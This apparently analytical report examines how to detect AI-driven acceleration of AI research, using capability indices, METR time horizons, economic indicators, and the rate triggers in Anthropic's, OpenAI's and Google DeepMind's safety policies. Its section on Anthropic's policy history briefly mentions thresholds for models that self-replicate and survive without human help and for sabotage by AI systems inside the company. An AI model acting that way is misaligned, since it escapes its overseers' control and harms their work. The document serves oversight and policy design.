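Moving the breakpoint by one release barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the new slope depends on only one later model. If a policy requires action at 2x and doesn't specify the breakpoint, the same data can put the company above or below the threshold, depending on which breakpoint is used.

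That one model's score was also uncertain. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of its benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure it precisely. Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The size of the bend changed significantly when the company varied the data and the method.

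Anthropic uses the index to rule out acceleration caused by AI, reasoning that if general capabilities aren't accelerating, AI isn't accelerating them. This is reasonable unless growth in compute slows while AI is speeding up progress. The two effects could then cancel out, and the index would keep rising in a straight line.

### A jump or a faster pace?

One high score isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up or has jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. This was some evidence against a lasting acceleration, but it didn't affect the slope ratio, which uses only models that set a new record.

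By November there were more models to compare. Mowshowitz reports that METR's study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3x to 3x. An earlier estimate was about 1.7x, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the baseline instead as the twelve months before October 2025. An unchanged pace looked unlikely seven months after Mythos Preview, but the data were not enough to establish whether the pace had doubled.

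As Mowshowitz says, the internal models are hard to reconcile with a jump alone, but a jump followed by a smaller acceleration fits quite well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump when the Mythos family arrived and a later slope 1.63 times the old one. On that reading, a trigger set at 2x should not fire.

The acceleration that Epoch AI found around the arrival of reasoning models was both a jump and a bend. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward gradually did nearly as well. The fourth measure, built from a benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools,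 showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

### Was Claude only catching up?

The bend in Anthropic's scores could also mean that large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the public ECI down by company. The frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled with reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before.

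The timing is a problem for this explanation. Ho and colleagues' 2025 index already included reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic had such models before its pace changed. Its reasoning training may still have been small at first. Cotra reports that METR, which saw internal data, accepted that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration but judged that AI was probably the main reason it had continued. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgement.

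Faster progress leaves testers less time whatever its cause, so it may still be a concern for safety policy even if Anthropic was only catching up. Anthropic had also been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either bend, so now that Claude leads, nostalgebraist expects the frontier to move somewhat faster too. Future models could help show which explanation is right, because Anthropic's new pace should stay roughly constant if it was only adopting a known method late, but rise again if a feedback loop is strengthening.

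### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, hours of skilled human work. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At twice that pace, it would double about every 1.8 months.

Many errors in individual horizons have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that doubles every horizon raises the trend line without making it steeper, so a trigger based on the doubling time is less sensitive to such errors than one set at a specific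 horizon, such as 40 hours.

An error that grows with task length would be worse. If METR's strongest testers took the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Single estimates also become less precise as models approach the limits of the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. If the pace of progress doubled, a model's true horizon would take about nine months to reach the top of an equally wide interval around the old trend line. A line through several models would reveal the change sooner, but METR can't test every model promptly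 and skips some releases (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks were in the range relevant to the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and a company could buy more training data of that kind.

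Longer tasks take many hours of expert work to time. Having two experts each complete 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. Tasks that require judgement are also hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models could improve quickly at such work without lengthening a time horizon calculated from tasks with checkable answers, and that horizon could also lengthen quickly without models improving at such work.

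A capability index can't reliably fill this gap. Ho and colleagues found that their scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), and some forecasters have since extrapolated the horizons of newer models from their ECI scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's on its real work and 41 times as long as Google's.

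### When models use up the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When Tier 4 launched 14 months earlier, the best score was about 5%.

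Such a rise looks like acceleration but can occur without it. Suppose a model's capability grows at a constant pace and its score follows the S-shaped curve above, rising from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The score passes through 22%, 59% and 89% at 3.5-month intervals. The gains are 17, 38, 29 and 9 percentage points, so someone who watched only the score would see progress speed up and then slow down.

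Small scoring errors also matter more near the top of the curve. If α is 1, an extra percentage point at 50% adds 0.04 units of capability, while an extra point at 97.6% adds about 0.55. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore look like a large difference between models.

The tests most relevant to a takeoff have saturated as well. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on the automated AI research tasks that had served as rule-out tests. It also solved all 35 cybersecurity challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, in each of ten attempts.

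Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, doesn't depend on a supply of harder questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it would miss an acceleration that came from that stage.

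### Real bends and artefacts

A slope ratio shows how much the pace of progress has changed only if every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks can put models in the right order without showing how much better one is than another. If ten points at the top of the scale represent less improvement than ten points lower down, steady progress will appear to accelerate. Statistics alone can't show whether a bend comes from faster progress or from an uneven scale, but a bend is more convincing if it also appears on measures with different units, such as hours of human work.

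The scoring method can also create a bend. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. A model that begins to solve them may get too high a score. Anthropic checked for a similar problem by recalculating the index as it would have stood at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

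Release dates can also distort the apparent pace of progress. Suppose scores usually rise 16 points a year and a new model scores 8 points more than the last one. If it comes out after two months, progress appears three times as fast as usual. If the company waits another two months to release the same model, progress appears 1.5 times as fast as usual. The delay between building a model and announcing it can easily have an effect this large. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and METR (2026) had recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before that model's release. A company should therefore date its models by when they first reached a fixed stage of development, such as the start of internal use. Outsiders usually know only the release dates. Epoch AI corrects for bursts of releases by filling in the days between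 record-setting models with a straight line, and its main conclusions held with and without this correction.

### How many more models?

Two models that follow a suspected bend are enough to draw a new line, but that line will also reflect the random error in both scores. If *n* models appear at equal intervals of τ years, and their scores typically scatter by *s* points around the true trend, the standard error of the new slope is

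(s / τ) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

Suppose the pace rises from 15 to 30 points a year and a new frontier model appears every two months. The table shows how many more models are needed to detect the change after the first one that scores above the old trend. To count as detection, the slopes must differ by at least two standard errors, allowing for the possibility that the first model was a one-time jump.

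| Typical scatter | To confirm that the pace has risen at all | To distinguish 2x from 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 more models (4 months) | 3 more models (6 months) |
| 2 points | 3 more models (6 months) | 5 more models (10 months) |
| 4 points | 5 more models (10 months) | 7 more models (14 months) |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old slope and the date of the bend are known exactly. Anthropic considered a one-point gap between Opus 4.7 and the old trend to be within the error bars, so a scatter of one or two points seems plausible. With that much scatter, a company would need two or three more models to confirm an acceleration, and three to five to show that it was closer to 2x than to 1.5x. Five models would take ten months, during which a company moving at double speed would make as much progress as it would in 20 months at the old pace.

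Testing more often helps only a little. With a scatter of two points, testing a new model every month instead of every two months would shorten the wait for the first kind of confirmation from six months to five, while halving the scatter would shorten it to four. A developer that wants an earlier warning should therefore probably spend money on harder and more reliable tests before paying for more frequent ones.

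## Could economic growth serve as a trigger?

Unlike benchmark scores, economic growth doesn't saturate, and no company can change the figure by delaying a release or choosing which tests to run. This helps explain why theorists such as Christiano used growth to define takeoff. It adds up AI's effects on every industry, whatever mix of skills the models have. It also has a long baseline. According to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the US economy has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947.

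That last advantage is weaker than it used to be. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double. The forecast increase is more than 1% of US output, which is around $30 trillion. A few companies can therefore speed up national growth by building data centres, before the AI in them has done any work. The net effect is smaller because much of the equipment is imported, as Econbrowser points out.

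### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked which statistics would change if a takeoff were approaching. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which rapid progress in information technology pushes economic growth above 20% a year.

In Nordhaus's model, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how easily information capital (computers and software) can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, better computers eventually make little difference because the economy still needs scarce workers. If it is above 1, capital does more and more of the production, including the production of new capital, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with capital improving by 10% a year. Growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of national income passed 80%, and exceeded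 the range of his chart after about 70 years.

He then checked US data for six signs of this process.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to say which side | Unclear |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | No |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes, but 80% is due around 2100 |
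| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, mainly in software and other intellectual property | Yes, but more than 100 years from the critical level |
| Unmeasured gains from computers raising productivity in other industries | No broad rise | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but his two distant dates come from extending past trends, which a takeoff would break. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share rises from 40% to 80% once effective capital per worker (capital adjusted for its quality) has grown about 7,800-fold. That would take 94 years at 10% annual growth, but only 13 years if effective capital doubled every year. AI chips are still a small part of all capital, so 13 years isn't a forecast, but the calculation shows that the date of 2100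 offers little reassurance.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates the exercise every month. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the lab expects this ratio to eventually fall in a takeoff, as each unit of capital produces more. The lab also added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026, the lab rated six indicators as neutral, including growth in output and in productivity, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. In February, the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had argued that a productivity revival was under way (Fortune, 2026).

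These ratings would make awkward triggers. The lab estimates how much each indicator would normally vary around its 2010 level, and counts the top 20% of that range as at least mild evidence. With 12 indicators, chance alone would put two or three in the top 20%. An indicator can also get a strong rating by continuing to rise as it did before the AI boom, and capital's share has done this. The rating for interest rates went from neutral to mild between June and July, although the lab described them in the same words both times.

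### How GATE links automation to output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that follows the whole chain from investment in AI to economic growth. Investment in chips and research produces effective compute. Effective compute determines what fraction of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for them. Human and digital workers then produce output, part of which goes back into AI. The last step uses the equation

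Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is output, A is general efficiency, K is physical capital, and F is inputs in fixed supply, such as land. T combines all labour tasks, and the exponents α and μ set how much output depends on capital and land. In GATE, the tasks are complements, so a shortage of labour for one task limits the value of the others.

For example, suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI supplies unlimited labour for half of them. T doubles if the displaced workers leave the workforce and quadruples if they all move to the remaining tasks. If T has an exponent of 0.6 and capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of about 1.5 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. Over ten years, that is growth of only 4% to 9% a year, even though AI has taken over half of all tasks.

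GATE leaves out some effects that would speed up growth and some that would slow it. It holds A constant, so AI can't raise output through discoveries in medicine or materials. But it assumes a planner who invests for the good of society, whereas real companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and probably invest less. In an optional version, the planner doesn't know how far automation will go. The possible paths look identical at first, and then some level off before AI can do everything. A regulator watching output would also be unable to tell early on which path the economy was following.

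### Why growth moves late

Companies take time to adopt AI. US workers were using generative AI in only 5.7% of their work hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If it made them 25% more productive during those hours, total output would be about 1.4% higher.

Even fast adoption may barely affect growth figures if it happens in one sector. Suppose a sector receives 1% of all spending, and AI doubles its output every year for three years. If the price has to fall by 75% before customers buy twice as much, spending on the sector halves each year, and so does the sector's weight in the growth figures. The last column shows the average of growth at old prices and growth at new prices, the method US statisticians use.

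| Year | Sector's output | Price | Share of all spending | Percentage points added to national growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 0.25% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.13% | 0.2 |

The sector's output has grown eightfold. The extra output would be worth 7% of the economy at the original prices, but it adds only about one percentage point to national growth over the three years combined. Nordhaus found a mild version of this pattern in US consumer spending since 1929, where the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. But information technology's share rose as its prices fell, so AI services might not follow the example.

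Free services are even harder to count because they have no price. Nordhaus accepted that official figures understate growth in some sectors, such as mobile phones. But he argued that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them would appear to become more productive for no clear reason, and up to 2014 they had not.

The figures also arrive late and then change. On 29 October 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth from July to September at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later the estimate was 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The 0.9-point revision is larger than what the sector in the example adds to growth in any year. A third estimate is still to come (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Anything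 AI did in early July was therefore absent from the growth figures for almost four months, about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double.

### Revenue and investment

AI companies' revenue shows how much customers will pay for AI, which benchmarks don't measure. But revenue depends on prices as well as use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices 20% lower than those of Fable 5.1, so the company has to sell 25% more to earn the same amount, even though the new model is more capable. Revenue also leaves out a company's own use of AI. If a developer moved half its chips from serving customers to automated research, its revenue might fall while its progress accelerated.

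Capital spending is an earlier sign because companies build data centres before they use them. Wachter and Wachter point out that the largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion, and they infer from the spending how large a productivity boom the companies expect. The companies may be wrong, though, and spending also depends on financial markets. If share prices fell and lenders became cautious, companies might cancel data centres while AI research continued to accelerate on the chips they already had. A rise in share prices could also increase investment without any change in the technology.

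Interest rates have a similar problem. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so expectations of a takeoff should raise rates. Heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

### Labour's share and young workers' jobs

Labour's share of income, the part that doesn't go to capital, has been falling for decades. Payroll records are available sooner and are more detailed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 25,000 US firms monthly. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

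Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. One study attributes it to remote work, and another found the same pattern by age in Denmark but no connection with whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Even if AI is the cause, the hiring figures reflect how employers use existing models more than how fast new ones are improving.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI could do paid work, so its results can come before employers adopt AI. It includes 240 projects, most from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

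The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The second part of this rise was three or four times as fast as the first in percentage points, but only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast on the S-shaped curve that capability indices use. Better testing conditions may also explain part of the gain, since the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts.

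The choice of judges matters even more. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Anthropic's 41.3% is comparable with the original 2.5% only if human judges applied the same standard.

The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people or waiting for results, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. It also doesn't mean that freelancers have lost that much work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

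The index can also rise suddenly, because it counts only work that a client would accept. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave partial credit for tasks from their own workplace, and Fable 5.1 scored 65% on average. The same model produced acceptable work on only 17.9% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The tasks differ, but if many projects were nearly good enough, a modest improvement could have made a large number of them acceptable at once. The index is probably the most useful economic sign available for a safety policy. It comes close to Davidson's measure of the share of tasks that AI could readily do, although it doesn't cover AI research.

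### Backstop, or trigger for tax and labour measures?

Economic growth is not among the four kinds of threshold that the Frontier Model Forum distinguished in 2025. Anthropic's rate trigger is based on AI capabilities, and the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are based on training compute.

Economic growth would respond far too slowly to serve as the main trigger. In the earlier scenario where AI research becomes five times as fast within six months, output has risen by only about 4% at that point. Growth of 3% a year would therefore be little evidence that AI research isn't accelerating. The best argument for including growth is that it could serve as a backstop if developers hide their strongest models or every other indicator fails. Sustained growth of 20% a year would be hard to explain without AI, and the evidence would come from outside the AI companies.

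A backstop would have to average growth over several quarters, since recovery from a recession can produce one quarter of very fast growth. If growth jumped from 3% to 30% a year, a four-quarter average would pass a 20% threshold after three quarters. Publishing the data would take another month, so the trigger would fire ten months after the jump. By then a government could still limit how widely people use AI, but it would be too late to test the models before they became powerful.

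The case for an economic trigger is stronger for tax and labour measures, because the economic change is itself the problem they address. A delay of several months does less harm, and a government can reverse a mistaken tax change or training subsidy. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 50%, tax revenue falls from 24% of national income to 22.5%. A law could automatically raise the tax on capital as labour's share falls.

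Economic growth would be the wrong trigger for such a law, and wages might be too. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Aid for workers should therefore depend on employment and pay, while a tax rule should depend on how income is split between labour and capital.

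## Which definition does each company's safety policy adopt?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all look for takeoff in AI research rather than in economic growth. Each has a level trigger, for AI that can replace researchers, and a rate trigger, for AI progress well above its earlier pace. Anthropic sets its rate trigger at twice the earlier pace and OpenAI at five times, while Google DeepMind gives no number.

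### Anthropic: double the pace, observed or expected

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated research applies to any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, the company assesses only AI research. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if either the substitution test or the acceleration test is met.

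The substitution test is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those people cost. The cost allowance makes the test trigger earlier. If the price of a given level of performance falls 5x to 10x a year, as *The Price of Progress* found for benchmarks, AI gets within five times the cost of human staff about 8 to 12 months before it matches their cost. Requiring the models to replace all of the staff makes the test trigger later, since a model that did everything except choose the projects would fail.

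The acceleration test has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" its AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues, so a single jump doesn't count.

The new pace has to be double each of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Suppose the company would expect 14 points a year on a capability index, and its best sustained run was 18. The trigger then fires at 36 points a year, not 28. Including the best sustained run avoids false alarms after an ordinary good year. Because both baselines assume little AI contribution, they don't rise as AI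 speeds up research, provided that Anthropic correctly dates when AI's help became significant. If it chooses too late a date, AI-assisted progress enters the baseline and raises the threshold.

Anthropic illustrates "double" with effective compute. If training compute grows 3x in a year and algorithms become 3x more efficient, effective compute grows 9x. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81x growth, so doubling the pace means growing 81x in one year, not 18x. In general, if the baseline is growth by a factor of b per year, k times that pace is growth by a factor of bᵏ per year.

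Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress is not enough to double the overall pace on this scale. If AI raises algorithmic progress from 3x to 9x a year while compute still grows 3x, the total rises from 9x to 27x a year, which is only 1.5 times the old pace, since 9^1.5 = 27. Doubling the overall pace would mean reaching 81x. With the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 27x in a year, or three times as fast as before, which is the threshold Davidson proposed for software progress.

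Anthropic doesn't specify how long the doubled pace must last before it counts. The word "expect" matters more, because it lets the company act on a forecast before the stronger models exist. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on future models and its overall rate of progress.

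### How Anthropic's wording changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic changed that threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling. The 1,000x figure described earlier applied to the upper threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite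 of the policy, followed two weeks later. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic's main worry at that level had been sabotage by AI systems inside the company, and a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings now covers that risk.

Version 3.0 described acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. These are very different triggers because, with the constants Redwood Research uses, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up total progress only about 1.3 times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified the pace of progress.

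Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which growth in compute slows and models would gain only 8 points a year without AI's help, but AI doubles that to the usual 16. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, since the trend might well continue without accelerating. That reading is reasonable if the aim is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, as Anthropic says it is, but it also means that the company's dependence on AI for research can grow a great deal without setting off the trigger. In the same changelog, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

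### OpenAI: a generation in one fifth of the time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. High is defined by uplift. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. If one assistant per researcher counts as a doubling of labour, Redwood's constants again imply that total progress would be at most about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI should therefore reach High well before the pace of progress doubles.

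In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, according to Fortune (2026). That goal is defined by what the system can do, while the High threshold is defined by how much more the researchers achieve, so meeting one doesn't show whether the other has been met.

OpenAI uses the term Critical for recursive self-improvement, and either of two indicators is enough to meet the definition. The leading indicator is a research agent better than human scientists. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. This baseline depends on which dates one uses,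 since about 14 weeks passed between the preview of o1 and the announcement of o3, but about 19 between their full releases.

"Several months" makes the lagging indicator very late. If it means six, then before the test is met OpenAI will have made

5 × 6 months = 30 months, or 2.5 years

of progress at the 2024 rate. At four weeks per generation, that is six or seven generations of models. If "several" means three months, it is 15 months of progress, and if it means nine, almost four years. All these figures assume that the pace jumps straight from 1x to 5x. If it first climbs steadily over a year, that year adds another three years' worth, for a total of 5.5. And a company that held a steady 4x for two years would make eight years of progress without ever meeting the test.

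OpenAI's level is also much further from Anthropic's than 5 is from 2, because the multiple acts as an exponent on annual growth. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9x a year, five times the pace is 9⁵, or about 59,000x a year, compared with 81x at twice the pace. If compute still grew 3x a year, software would have to improve nine times as fast as before. On the more pessimistic estimates of the compute bottleneck discussed earlier, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers couldn't achieve that without more chips. If those estimates are right, AI could take over all of OpenAI's research without ever triggering the lagging indicator.

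### The critique of OpenAI's red line

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that the red line comes too late and rounds the result up to three years. It also rejects the leading indicator, arguing that once an AI is better than the best human researchers, the warning is already too late.

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical and for models the company forecasts will reach it. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so it doesn't have to wait for 2.5 years of progress to accumulate before acting. But it has published no method for making the forecast, which leaves the timing to the company's judgement.

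The post also objects that nobody could measure the lagging indicator. OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms improve, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that a 5x acceleration might be within the measurement error. That overstates the problem, because the interval spans a factor of only about three, and some of the error cancels when the same method measures both periods. The missing definitions are more serious, since better data wouldn't supply them. "Superhuman research-scientist agent" is also undefined, and a model might already be better than people at choosing some experiments while being unable to run a project.

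Another complaint is that OpenAI makes the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management accepts or rejects. A committee of the board has oversight. According to the post, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI has argued that companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but public reporting would still leave the decision with the company.

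The post instead proposes halting when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The author estimated that this left about two years to prepare. That looks generous, because going from the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 to two months of full-time work, or about 330 hours, takes just under five doublings, or about 17 months at the post's rate of 3.5 months each. The proposal is at least a concrete commitment, but measuring a horizon that long would take a lot of labor. Having two people each complete 50 two-month tasks would take 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work for one person.

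No one defends OpenAI in the replies under the post. One commenter wanted to stop AI development immediately and was told that a future red line is politically easier to accept than one today.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the current version may not last much longer. The existing thresholds still applied in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used them to classify a model as Critical in cybersecurity.

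The limits on loss that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November would be a different kind of trigger, because applying them wouldn't require working out how much of the research AI had done. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss per token falls to about 0.68–0.7. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a model predicts at each step.) In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second seems to have entered Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

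### Google DeepMind: faster than history

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

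The acceleration level is a lagging indicator, because a model reaches it only after progress has already sped up. The previous version, from February 2025, was more precise. It covered models that *could* cause such an acceleration as well as those that had, named 2020–2024 as the baseline, and gave 2x as an example of a substantial acceleration. The current version, published seven months later, dropped all three. Flexible wording has some merit, given how often Anthropic has had to fix its own, but "substantially" leaves the level as open to dispute as "dramatic" would.

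Google's automation level is a leading indicator, and how strict it is depends on what "any" means. If it means "at least one", a model that could replace a single small team would qualify, long before it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. If it means "every", the two companies' tests are nearly the same, except that Google's is stricter about cost.

The table takes the three companies' rate triggers through the seven parts.

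| Part | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Aggregate AI capabilities | Time per generation of models | AI progress, not defined further |
| Baseline | Expected pace and fastest sustained pace, both without much AI help | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Level | 2x | 5x | "Substantially" faster |
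| Time window | None for the new pace | "Several months" | None |
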